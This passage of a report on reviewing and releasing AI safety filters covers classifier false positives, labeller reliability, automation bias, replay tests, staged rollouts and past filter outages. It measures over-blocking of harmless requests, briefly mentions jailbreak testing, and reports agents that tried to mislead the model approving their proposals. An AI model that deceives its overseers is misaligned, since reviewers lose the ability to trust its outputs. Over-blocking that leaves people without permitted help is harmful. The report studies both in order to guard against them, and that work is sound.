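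People at Anthropic chose the broad boundary knowingly, and people narrowed it by editing the policy text, so this case doesn't show what happens when nobody reviews a generated filter. It is better evidence that a constitution is a practical place to apply human judgement, because changing one document altered the classifier's behaviour on a whole subject. Outside experts could also comment on the text without knowing how to train classifiers.

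The new classifier's accuracy is uncertain. If the 85% drop in fallbacks consists entirely of requests that Anthropic now considers acceptable, at least 85% of the launch filter's biology blocks were unnecessary by the company's present standard. But some of the drop could come from dangerous requests that the new classifier misses, and the announcement gives no miss rate. It reports only that the company verified that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

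The meaning of the 85% also changed. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described it as the reduction in fallbacks for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, not in all biology-related fallbacks. The overall reduction could therefore be well below 85%. Suppose the launch filter produced 1,000 biology fallbacks, 900 on harmless questions and 100 on dual-use research that the company still blocks. Cutting the 900 by 85% leaves 135, so the total falls to 235, a reduction of 76.5%.

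Fable 5.1, the model introduced in that announcement, also brought a change in cybersecurity, and here the two descriptions differ more. One passage reports 60% fewer false positives, the figure that ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* repeated. Another reports about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic attributes part of the improvement to a new policy that allows the model to look for software vulnerabilities. When a company permits something it used to block, interventions fall even if the classifier is no more accurate.

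There is somewhat more evidence about misses in cybersecurity than in biology. Anthropic ran its own attacks on the new safeguards, commissioned tests from two outside organisations, and had the security company Gray Swan run automated tests. None of these tests found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This is reassuring about the worst failures, but it doesn't give a miss rate or show how many lesser failures the narrower filter allows.

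All these reductions are Anthropic's own figures, and nobody outside the company seems to have repeated the MMLU study on the new classifier. Repeating it would take little work, since it uses only 120 questions, and would show whether high-school biology questions now get through. Testing whether harmful questions also get through would require a second set of questions and people qualified to judge the answers.

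The number of fallbacks may also understate their effect. After a fallback in one of Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays with the less capable model until the user switches back, and the original request can then trigger the filter again. Developers may have to pay for a mistaken block, because Anthropic charges for some requests that its biology classifier blocks before the model has written anything. Anthropic's reasons are that charging discourages coordinated attacks and that false positive rates are lowest in biology and two other categories.

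Anthropic asks users to report wrongful blocks and uses the reports to narrow its filters. SESG has no such way to account for over-blocking. But the reports come from people who are still trying to use the model for the blocked subject, so they leave out those who have given up.

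## How reliable are the reviewers, human and machine?

Measuring a filter's false positive rate requires deciding which requests were harmless. People make some of these decisions and models make others, and both make enough mistakes to change whether a filter looks good or bad.

### Labelling single requests

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *OR-Bench*, compared people with models as labellers. They had used software to write thousands of prompts that sound harmful but aren't, and they needed to remove any that really were harmful. As a trial, three hired workers, one expert and a panel of three language models labelled the same 100 prompts:

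| Rater | Correct overall | Correct on safe prompts | Correct on toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 75% | 73.3% | 80% |
| Worker 2 | 78% | 77.3% | 80% |
| Worker 3 | 71% | 72.0% | 68% |
| Expert | 94% | 94.7% | 92% |
| Model panel | 93% | 96.0% | 84% |

The panel used models from 2024, so current models may do better. More fundamentally, the researchers had no independent answer key. They counted a label as correct if it matched the majority of these same five raters, so each rater's vote helped decide whether that rater was right. If the expert, the panel and just one worker made the same mistake, it counted as correct.

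The expert was one of the paper's authors and knew the guidelines better than the workers. The workers objected to a prompt asking for "controversial methods for gaining wealth quickly" because they thought it concerned something illegal. Their objection was partly an error and partly a disagreement about where to draw the boundary.

The trial is therefore good evidence that hired workers often depart from what a policy's authors intend. It does little to show that a panel of models judges as well as an expert. The evidence is especially thin for harmful prompts, because the percentages imply that only 25 of the prompts were toxic, and that the expert passed 2 of them and the panel 4.

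Cui and colleagues report 43% agreement among the three workers, which is encouraging. If this is the share of prompts on which all three gave the same label, it is about what their accuracy would produce if they made mistakes independently. In that case, a majority vote would be right about 84% of the time, which is better than any of them alone.

Simple agreement can also mislead. Two experts later checked 1,319 of the hardest prompts and agreed on more than 97%. But they flagged only 38 prompts between them, so their agreement would have exceeded 97% even if they had never flagged the same one. Researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

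kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if two raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. Several studies use it to compare raters. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) applies it to judgements of whether a model's answer broke a given rule. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, trained a classifier to pick out borderline prompts, those it rated 35% to 65% likely to be harmful, and collected human labels for them. *IndicSafe* (2026) compares GPT-4o with human labellers on safety in South Asian languages, and *MHSafeEval* (2026) compares a model with two experts on harmful answers in mental-health counselling.

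| Judgement | Raters compared | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Broken rules (*EUDAIMONIA*) | Two people | 0.76 |
| Broken rules (*EUDAIMONIA*) | Model and person | 0.71 |
| Borderline prompts (Ferrao and colleagues) | Two people | 0.55 |
| Harmful instructions (*IndicSafe*) | Model and people | 0.71 |
| Ambiguous prompts (*IndicSafe*) | Model and people | 0.56 |
| Counselling answers (*MHSafeEval*) | Model and expert | 0.33 to 0.39 |

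The last row shows why correcting for chance matters. The model agreed with one of the experts on 86.8% of answers, but chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement.

On clear cases, models seem to agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports the same for two model judges, though from only 80 examples. Agreement is lower on borderline cases, and an attack-and-defence cycle produces many of them because it searches for requests near the filter's boundary.

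Disagreement between reviewers limits how much a high test score can mean. If labels are evenly split between two categories, a kappa of 0.55 corresponds to agreement on about 78% of prompts. The human labels that Ferrao and colleagues collected matched the published labels on only 72% of the same prompts. A filter that scored 95 on such prompts would mostly have learned the labelling habits of whoever labelled the test.

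### Deference to a proposed answer

A person who approves generated work usually sees the software's answer before forming their own. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied this in a randomised experiment with 2,784 people. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse-gas emissions "according to the AI", and decided whether the figure was correct. The researchers chose the figures themselves to control the errors.

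Participants caught 82% of figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that broke the written rules on what to count, although the rules were on the screen. The 31% seems to come from very few tables, so it is imprecise. But it is the most relevant result for filters, because a reviewer of generated training data has to notice when a plausible label contradicts the policy.

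Half of the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. Compared with the other half, they accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no lower. An operator that mainly wants reviewers to catch faults should therefore make rejecting a sample as easy as approving it.

People with sceptical views of AI caught more errors. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no effect, and neither did showing people three wrong figures at the start, though one might expect that to make them more careful. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many errors came from deferring to the suggestions and how many from the difficulty of the task.

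The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this experiment, along with evidence from aviation and medical diagnosis, in discussing automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was much weaker or absent where experts did tasks from their own work. Sangfor's analysts would therefore probably defer less to automated output than paid strangers, provided they have time to think.

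Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output, and can disregard or override it. High-risk systems include those used for hiring or for grading students. The article usually doesn't cover a chatbot's safety filter unless the filter is part of such a system.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law. Awareness is a modest requirement, because a reviewer can know about automation bias and still approve a bad batch. The article sets a stricter rule for identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts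 on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

### Missing rare faults

A reviewer who doesn't defer to the software can still miss faults because they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with people searching images for a target. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport security staff are also susceptible.

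In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. The experiments used images, so the percentages don't carry over to reading prompts, but reading hundreds of correct labels in a row probably makes a reviewer's attention wander too.

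Human review may become less reliable as generators improve. A reviewer who finds most of the faults in a poor batch will probably find a smaller share of the faults in a good one. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that a reviewer's record on early batches will hold as quality improves.

Few remedies for missed rare targets work well. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that helped was adding short periods with many targets and telling participants how they had done, but it also produced more false alarms. False alarms are a serious problem in radiology but a small one in reviewing training data, where someone just has to look at the sample again.

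Rewards may help if they favour the rare cases. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards for different targets improved the detection of rare ones, though a target's frequency still mattered more than its reward. The bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment rewarded accuracy in general, which may be one reason it didn't help.

### Too much to review

The best recent evidence on volume comes from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling output with AI tools, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the company's code). The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, and compared each developer's output before and after they began using the tools.

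Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The company also had more developers, so total pull requests increased by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers increased by a factor of only 1.5. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
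| Reviewed by software | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful review, and most of the extra work received only a quick approval or none. The total number of pull requests tripled, while the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

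The company saw no obvious collapse in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and AI-written changes were no more likely than others to be reversed. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments, so reviewers weren't simply approving whatever a machine had written.

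The data come from one company, whose developers chose when to start using AI. Some of the doubling reflects other changes at the company, and the researchers' preferred estimate of the gain linked to AI is 1.46 times. But the increase in workload was counted directly, so uncertainty about its cause doesn't matter much for reviewers.

The study helps predict how people's attention changes when the amount of generated work doubles, but its reassuring result on quality is much harder to apply to filters. Faulty code often breaks something a developer or customer notices, whereas harmful answers that get past a filter often go unreported. He and colleagues also warn that reversals don't capture every defect or long-term maintenance problem. A low rate of reversed filter updates would be even weaker evidence of quality, because an operator can't reverse an update for a fault it never learns about.

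### The case for model reviewers

Models can review everything, and they cost far less than people. Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *AI vs. Human Moderators*, compared how well professional reviewers and six models identified which of 1,500 videos advertisers would want to avoid. The professional reviewers had an F1 score of 98 and cost $974. The two best models each scored 91 and cost $28 and $56.

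The researchers work for Zefr, a company that sells this kind of screening. The human score is also less independent than the models' scores, because a senior colleague produced it by checking a sample of the reviewers' work. If that colleague could see the original labels, deference to them may have raised the score. Still, a model with 98% recall, against 97% for the human reviewers, is clearly useful, although its precision was lower, at 84% against 98%.

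Models don't tire, and their biases are often predictable. Kath and colleagues describe research in which some models consistently flagged too little abuse and others, after safety training, flagged too much. An operator who knows which way a model errs can adjust for it. But a consistent model can also repeat the same mistake thousands of times, and other models may make it too. All six models in Levi and colleagues' test classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content.

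More model reviewers therefore add less than one would expect from their number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of scientific papers and found that pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same passage in 20.9% of cases, compared with 3.4% for pairs of human reviewers and 5.1% for pairs of one AI and one human. Of the points that only the AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct. So a mixed panel should find more than a panel of either kind alone, at least on this kind of task.

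An operator can also create agreement by choosing the panel's members. Cui and colleagues left out Claude 3 Opus, which labelled many more prompts as toxic and agreed with two of the chosen models only 53% and 56% of the time. It may well have been too strict, but removing a model that disagrees with the others makes a panel look more reliable whether or not that model was right.

A model's score also depends on the test. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2025) reports an average F1 of 92 for established moderation models on a machine-written test. On human-labelled data, OpenAI's moderator scored 77 and Meta's Llama Guard 74. Machine-written tests probably make models look better than they are, but some of the gap comes from poor human labels, such as an "unsafe" label on a message that said only that its writer had eaten yellow snow as a child.

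Someone can also write text to manipulate a model's verdict. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a few agents tried to mislead the model that approved their proposals. People fall for cover stories too, but an attacker with access to a similar model can try thousands of versions before submitting one. Single words can mislead models even without an attacker. Cui and colleagues found that their model judges sometimes flagged harmless questions for containing a word such as "illegal".

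### Dividing the work

The simplest arrangement is to let a model screen everything and have people check what it flags. In Levi and colleagues' test, the model with 98% recall would have flagged about 960 of the 1,500 videos. Having people check only those would have cut the total cost from $974 to about $680 and missed roughly 20 of the 823 unsuitable videos. The saving would be larger in ordinary traffic, where a much smaller share is unsuitable.

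For generated training data, people can instead decide the cases on which two models disagree. The models on Cui and colleagues' panel disagreed on about 17% or 18% of prompts. At that rate, a batch of 4,000 samples would leave about 700 to read, which would take almost six hours at thirty seconds each. Faults should be more common in these cases than in the rest of the batch, which also helps reviewers stay alert.

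This arrangement can't find errors that both models share, such as the one about caffeine, so people also need to read a random sample of the cases where the models agree.

Experts are most useful for deciding what the policy should count as harmful. Reading thousands of samples wastes their time, but the hired workers' results suggest that people without their knowledge will fill gaps in a policy differently. Ferrao and colleagues offer a practical way to find those gaps by letting labellers choose between "completely safe", "uncertain but safe", "uncertain but harmful", and "completely harmful". An expert could then read the uncertain cases and clarify the policy, instead of letting a majority vote settle each case.

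For the cases that matter most, two people should judge separately, without seeing the model's verdict or each other's. The experts in *MHSafeEval* judged without seeing the model's verdict. Reviewers can't defer to a verdict they haven't seen, and disagreements between the two reveal cases that a single reviewer would have decided without flagging. Using two reviewers doubles the work, and both can still miss a rare fault, so this method suits a sample or a set of test cases better than a whole batch.

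### Testing reviewers with known faults

An operator can measure reviewers by secretly adding samples that it knows to be wrong. Suppose a reviewer reads 400 real samples from a batch, mixed with 20 that carry deliberately wrong labels. The reviewer flags 14 of the 20, a catch rate of 70%, and finds 7 wrong labels among the real samples:

estimated wrong labels = 7 / 0.70 = 10

About 3 wrong labels therefore probably remain among the 400. This estimate is rough because a result of 14 out of 20 is compatible with a true catch rate from about 46% to 88%. That range alone would put the total number of wrong labels between 8 and 15. A low catch rate also affects how many cases people must review to accept a batch.

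If the reviewer caught 70 of 100 inserted faults, the range for the catch rate would narrow to between 60% and 79%. But more than a fifth of the samples would then be faulty, and people find faults more easily when they are common, so the test would overstate how well the reviewer does on an ordinary batch. It is better to insert five faults in each of twenty batches and combine the results.

The inserted faults must also resemble real ones. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants caught 82% of wrong digits but only 31% of errors against the written rules. If an operator tested its reviewers only with obvious faults and measured a catch rate of 82%, it would infer from 7 discovered wrong labels that there were about 9 in total. If the real faults were errors against the policy and reviewers caught only 31% of them, the total would be about 23.

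A reviewer who flags everything would catch every inserted fault, so the test also needs correct samples that look suspicious. The operator can give the same test to a model reviewer, preferably with faults written by people, because a model may recognise its own kind of mistake less often. Someone has to remove the inserted faults before training begins, or the filter will learn from them.

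## What must a batch pass before and after it takes effect?

Before approving a batch, a reviewer needs evidence of what it would change for the service's users. Generated samples alone are not enough, even for an attentive reviewer. After approval, the operator has to release the new filter in a way that limits the damage if the approval was a mistake.

### What the reviewer needs to see

The review should start from a plain statement of what the batch will newly block and what it must still allow. Take an invented batch against phishing, the use of fake messages to get people's money or passwords:

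- **Newly block:** requests to write or improve a message that impersonates a bank or public body.
- **Still allow:** questions about whether a message is genuine, translations of suspicious messages, and examples for staff training.

A person should write this statement before software generates anything. If software wrote it afterwards, it would probably describe whatever the batch happens to do. The second line is easy to leave out, but it gives testers a list of the harmless requests that the batch puts at risk.

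The batch also needs a record of the report or request that prompted each item, the model that wrote it, whoever checked it, and the version of the policy text they used. If a reviewer finds a wrong label that came from an outdated policy text, the operator can use this record to find every other sample with the same origin. The record also helps guard against planted evidence, because it would show if thousands of samples came from requests sent by two accounts.

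The third item is a pair of held-out tests, one with attacks and one with harmless near-misses, such as a customer's question that quotes a scam message in full. Reviewers should see recall and the false positive rate separately. They also need some tests held in reserve until the first ones have been used to choose between candidate filters.

### A replay comparison, from traffic to verdict

Tests contain the requests that somebody thought to include. A replay comparison uses what people really asked. Suppose the operator of the phishing filter has recorded one day's traffic, a million requests, and runs the old and new filters on all of it (the numbers are invented):

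| | New filter blocks | New filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| Old filter blocks | 1,130 | 70 |
| Old filter allows | 620 | 998,180 |

Total blocks rise from 1,200 to 1,750, an increase of 0.055% of traffic, which looks harmless. To find out whether it is, reviewers read the 690 requests on which the filters disagree. At thirty seconds each, that takes one person just under six hours. They label each request without knowing which filter blocked it, so that they can't defer to either:

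| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Only the new filter blocks | 410 | 210 |
| Only the old filter blocks | 15 | 55 |

The new filter would catch 395 more harmful requests a day and block 155 more harmless ones. Many operators would accept that exchange for a filter against fraud. But the reviewers notice that 150 of the 210 newly blocked harmless requests come from people who pasted in a suspicious message and asked whether it was real or what it meant. The operator searches the whole recording and finds 400 such questions, of which the new filter would block 150 (37.5%). It would block 54 of the 240 in English (22.5%) and 96 of the 160 in other languages (60%).

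The reviewers should reject this batch. It violates the second line of its own statement, and the people affected are mostly those who have received a threatening message in a language they may read poorly. The next version needs more harmless samples that quote scam messages, especially in languages other than English. If the 15 harmful requests that only the old filter stopped turn out to be mostly fake invoices, the next version also has to restore the old filter's defence against them. The operator should then replay a different day's traffic, because the first day's disagreements have shaped the training data.

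A replay comparison can't measure recall, because it doesn't reveal which of the 998,180 requests that both filters allow are harmful. It also can't show how people would react to a block, for instance by rephrasing the request or giving up. If the new filter judges answers as well as requests, the operator has to generate an answer wherever the old filter blocked a request before the model replied, because the recording doesn't contain one. On a larger service there may be 69,000 disagreements instead of 690, and reviewers then have to read a random sample.

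### Groups of users and rules in combination

The fault in the phishing example showed up because language is easy to detect. Profession is harder to detect, since few users state it and an operator may have good reasons not to collect it. The operator can use the subject of a request as a proxy for profession, or compare results across business customers such as hospitals and law firms. It can also ask nurses, teachers and security professionals to submit requests from their ordinary work. This is the best option for small groups, which may contribute too few requests to a day's recording. With fifty groups, a few will look bad by chance, so reviewers should read further before rejecting a batch over one group's poor result.

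The last item is a test of the complete filter, including the rules already in service. A request has to get past every rule, so small false positive rates add up. One rule can also block what another exempts. If the phishing rule exempts translations but an older rule blocks any text with a suspicious link, a person who wants such a text translated still gets a refusal, and testing the new rule alone would miss the problem.

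These six items resemble, on a small scale, the five-step process in the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. In that process, a developer states what its safeguards must prevent, describes the safeguards, documents evidence that they work, plans regular reassessment, and decides whether all this is sufficient. The institute wants third parties to gather or assess some of the evidence. An outside body could audit a few past batches to check whether the operator's verdicts were sound, though it could not examine a new batch every day.

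The five steps concern misuse, and the institute's outline of them doesn't require evidence about blocked legitimate requests. A developer could apparently complete them all with a filter that blocked every request about biology. That may be acceptable when deciding whether a model is safe to release, but a batch also needs evidence about blocked legitimate requests, because any update can make the filter stricter or looser.

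*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) works through an argument of this kind, including an estimate of how much a model would help attackers. The paper calls the estimate a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters. Conservative assumptions are one response to uncertainty, but the paper warns that evaluations that are too conservative risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no reason. Batch reviews run the same risk more often, and staff will get used to overriding a review that raises an alarm over nearly every batch.

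### Which changes need a person?

Few operators could give every change the full review. Graham-Cumming (2019), in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, reports that Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic to websites, handled 476 changes to one set of security rules in 60 days, or one every three hours. An operator of AI filters can sort its changes by how much harm a mistake would do:

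| Route to approval | Typical changes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | Variants of an attack that the filter already covers, removal of duplicate rules | Few replay differences, with no common subject |
| Sampled review | A new attack technique, retrained weights | People read a random sample of the data and of the replay differences |
| Expert decision | A new prohibited subject, a changed exemption, any block that leads to a ban or a report to the police | Someone who knows the subject approves both the policy text and the results |

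By this standard, every SESG round would need at least a sampled review, because each one retrains the filter. The gambling round would have needed an expert.

A batch's measured effect should count for more than its description in choosing its review route. The phishing batch's 150 wrongly blocked requests on one subject are a reason to call in an expert, even if someone describes the batch as more variants of a familiar attack. The software that produces a batch shouldn't choose the route, because the quickest route involves no people, and a cycle that optimises for speed could come to favour descriptions that qualify for that route.

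At the same false positive rate, a classifier that sends people to a weaker model is much less dangerous than one that closes their accounts.

### Failures that approval didn't prevent

Three large failures of security filters show what can go wrong after a change has passed its checks. None involved an AI safety filter, but each operator had the same aim of getting new protection into service quickly.

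On 2 July 2019, a Cloudflare engineer released a new version of a firewall rule against cross-site scripting, an attack that plants malicious code in web pages. The change had been approved and had passed tests on requests the firewall should block and requests it should allow. Cloudflare released it in "simulate" mode, a shadow run in which the rule still has to read the traffic. The rule contained a text pattern that used up the computing power of Cloudflare's servers worldwide. Traffic reportedly fell by 80%, and the outage lasted 27 minutes.

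The procedure lacked a test of computing load and a staged release. Cloudflare released its other software in stages but exempted firewall rules so that it could respond to threats quickly. This change wasn't urgent, but Cloudflare released it by the fast route. Nobody skipped a step in the procedure, so a reviewer who followed it more closely wouldn't have helped. Cloudflare later inspected all 3,868 rules by hand for similar patterns, which it could have done gradually over years.

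CrowdStrike, whose security software runs on its customers' computers, had a worse failure on 19 July 2024. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a new detection rule required the software to check a 21st input when only 20 were supplied. The software read past the end of its data, and Windows crashed. An automated validator had passed the rule because it was written to assume there would be 21 inputs. Earlier tests hadn't exposed the fault because their rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never had to read it.

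The missing checks included running each new rule in the real program before release and, again, releasing the update in stages. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's estimate that the update affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, including some at hospitals and airlines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that protected only computers that hadn't yet received it. It took ten days to get about 99% of its Windows installations back online.

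CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company had relied partly on the validator and partly on the success of four earlier releases of the same type of rule. Those releases were weak evidence because none had used the faulty part. The validator was weak in the same way as a model that checks another model's labels, because it shared the mistaken assumption it needed to catch.

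The third failure most closely resembles a failure of a generated safeguard. Cloudflare uses a trained classifier to tell bots from people, and software rebuilt one of the classifier's input files every five minutes and sent it to the whole network. Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage of 18 November 2025 to a change in database permissions that filled this file with duplicate entries. The file exceeded a limit of 200 features, the program that read it failed, and most traffic didn't flow normally for about three hours. Cloudflare had no check that rejected a malformed file before it reached the servers, and no staged release for such files.

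For customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software, traffic kept flowing, but every request received a bot score of zero, so those who blocked bots would have turned away many real visitors. An AI filter could similarly keep returning verdicts on time after they had become meaningless, and an alarm that detects only crashes would miss the failure.

In all three cases, a staged release would probably have contained the damage, because the first servers or computers would have failed within minutes. These cases are good reasons to release AI filters in stages too, but they aren't evidence that stages would reveal a blind spot, which produces no crash and few complaints.

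### Shadow run, stages and rollback

Given Cloudflare's experience in 2019, an operator should start even a shadow run on a small share of traffic. The shadow run then provides measurements that a test on recorded traffic can't, such as the delay the new filter adds and its verdicts on attacks that appeared after the recording.

In a staged release, the filter takes effect in steps, perhaps for 1% of users, then 10%, then half. The operator should assign users, rather than individual requests, to the new filter. Otherwise an attacker could resend a blocked request until it reached the old filter, and ordinary users would get inconsistent answers.

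Before the first stage, someone has to decide what will stop the release. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan written after that year's outages, requires each team to define what counts as success or failure, the steps of the release, and what to do if a step fails. If a measurement shows a problem, software reverses the release without waiting for a person. CrowdStrike introduced similar stages, with a waiting period after each, and now lets customers choose when they receive updates.

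Such limits catch large faults much more easily than small ones. If the operator had skipped the replay comparison and released the phishing filter to 1% of traffic, it would have expected about 17 or 18 blocks a day instead of the old filter's 12. A limit of 30 would rarely stop the release by chance, and it would almost certainly catch a fault that tripled the number of blocks. But only about two of the day's blocks would be new mistakes, far too few to notice, so a staged release can't replace the reading that comes before it.

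An operator also needs a lower limit on blocks, since a sudden drop may mean that the filter has stopped working. The operator can send known attacks and known harmless requests through the live system all day and check the verdicts. In 2019, tests like these gave Cloudflare its first alarm three minutes after the release.

Rollback failed or stalled in several of these cases. In 2019, Cloudflare's rollback plan required building the complete firewall twice, and engineers couldn't log in to the control panel because the login system depended on the network that had failed. In November 2025, they had to stop the software that produced the bad file as well as restore an old one. An operator rolling back a filter from an attack-and-defence cycle likewise needs to stop the cycle, or the next round may rebuild the fault.

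Cloudflare reported in 2026 that its systems now reject a file they can't read and keep using the last good one. If no good file is available, each system either lets traffic through or stops it, depending on which would do less harm. The company also held an emergency drill with more than 200 staff. Deciding whether to let traffic through or stop it is harder for AI filters. A broken spam filter can reasonably let everything pass, but if a filter against weapons instructions breaks, it is safer to send the affected requests to a less capable model.

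Some filters should also have an expiry date. A rule against one jailbreak may go on blocking harmless requests long after attackers have moved on, because nobody has a reason to look at it. If the rule is due to expire, someone has to show what it has blocked recently and whether it's still worth keeping. This works less well for trained classifiers, because the operator can't switch off one learned behavior and has to remove the training examples behind it and retrain.

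### Filters that must go live before review

Sometimes a full review would take too long. If a newly published jailbreak gets dangerous instructions out of a model, a crude filter within the hour may do more good than a careful one the next day. The operator can still run the shortest tests, which check that the filter loads, stops the reported attack and allows a fixed set of harmless requests. The operator can also shorten the rollout stages to minutes instead of skipping them. Ten minutes on a small part of Cloudflare's network would probably have exposed the faulty rule of 2019.

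The emergency filter should take the mildest action that works, such as a fallback, and expire automatically after a set period, say 72 hours. It should stay on longer only if someone who didn't write it approves it after reviewing the full evidence, including a sample of what it has blocked. Without a time limit, the filter would stay on if a busy team never got around to reviewing it. An expiry date would also suit temporary over-blocking, such as Fable 5's launch filter for biology.

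A filter against catastrophic harm shouldn't lapse merely because the reviewers are late, so a named senior person can extend its time limit once and record the reason. The operator should also count how often it uses the emergency route, because if a third of all changes go that way, the route has become a way to avoid review.

Urgent work also creates side changes that seem too minor to review. In December 2025, Cloudflare was protecting customers from a serious vulnerability in React, a widely used tool for building websites. It released the protection in stages, but during the release staff noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the new settings. They switched the tool off through a system that reached every server within seconds (Cloudflare, 2025). This triggered an old bug, which for about 25 minutes affected sites that accounted for 28% of the company's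 traffic. Staff had followed the standard procedure, but nobody had used it on that type of rule before.

An emergency procedure therefore has to cover everything people change during the emergency, and its switches need to be tested in advance. In *Code Orange*, published two weeks later, Cloudflare acknowledged that near-instant release is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

### Complaints and the undoing of mistakes

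Rolling back to an old filter doesn't undo what the new one did to users. Discord, a chat platform, had this problem between May and July 2026. Its software compares uploaded images with known harmful material, and a match is supposed to pause the user's uploads until staff review the image. Because of a bug, the software banned the account instead. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the bans stayed in place even after staff had "reviewed and cleared those accounts".

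Discord's support team said the company had banned around 8,200 accounts, plus 200 more over one weekend in July. Its chief technology officer put the figures at about 8,000 and 200. He said the 200 had posted images with grids, such as chessboards, while the others had posted other harmless images. PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* (2026) attributes all the bans to grids, which seems to be a mistake.

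By Discord's account, the human reviewers reached the right verdict. The process lacked a check on what happened afterwards. A daily count of accounts that staff had cleared but that were still banned would have exposed the bug in May, because that count should have been zero. Discord said it had reinstated everyone, though Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) mentions a note in which X users disputed this.

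If an AI filter can suspend accounts, its operator should record every penalty and the filter version that caused it. After a rollback, the operator can then find the affected people and lift their penalties without waiting for complaints.

EU law requires some services to measure errors and hear complaints. Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires intermediary services, which carry or store what their users supply, to publish a content moderation report at least once a year. If they use automated tools, the report must give indicators of accuracy and the possible error rate, and describe the safeguards. Under Article 42, very large platforms must also break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. These reports are useful for comparing services, but one bad update can easily go unnoticed in a yearly figure.

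Article 20 covers a narrower group, online platforms, which store users' content and make it available to the public. They must let a user complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision such as removing the user's post or suspending their account. Qualified staff must supervise complaint handling, and the platform may not decide complaints by automated means alone. If a complaint shows that the decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. Both articles generally exempt small companies, unless they run a very large platform.

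A chatbot's refusal in a private conversation probably falls outside Article 20, because the conversation doesn't reach the public. Whether Article 15 applies is less clear, because a chatbot writes its own answers instead of carrying other people's content. Many operators of AI filters may therefore not be required by these articles to have a person reconsider a block. They still have a practical reason to do so, because each successful complaint gives them an example of harmless content that the filter wrongly blocked, which they can use to test the next batch.

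## How many cases must people review to accept a batch?

People should read at least a random sample of any batch used to retrain a filter, so someone has to decide how large the sample should be. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) observe in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* that people who check labelled data mostly choose a sample size without justifying it, and that their samples tend to be small. Even a random sample of a hundred cases can contain no errors when almost 3% of the batch's labels are wrong.

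### When the reviewer finds no errors

Suppose that a share p of the samples in a very large batch have the wrong label. A sample drawn at random is correct with probability 1 − p, and n samples are all correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the operator wants a batch this bad to look clean at most 5% of the time, it needs:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Since ln(0.05) is close to −3, n is about 3/p.

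| Error rate to rule out | Cases to read without finding an error | Time at thirty seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 2.5 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 25 hours |
| 0.05% | 5,990 | 50 hours |

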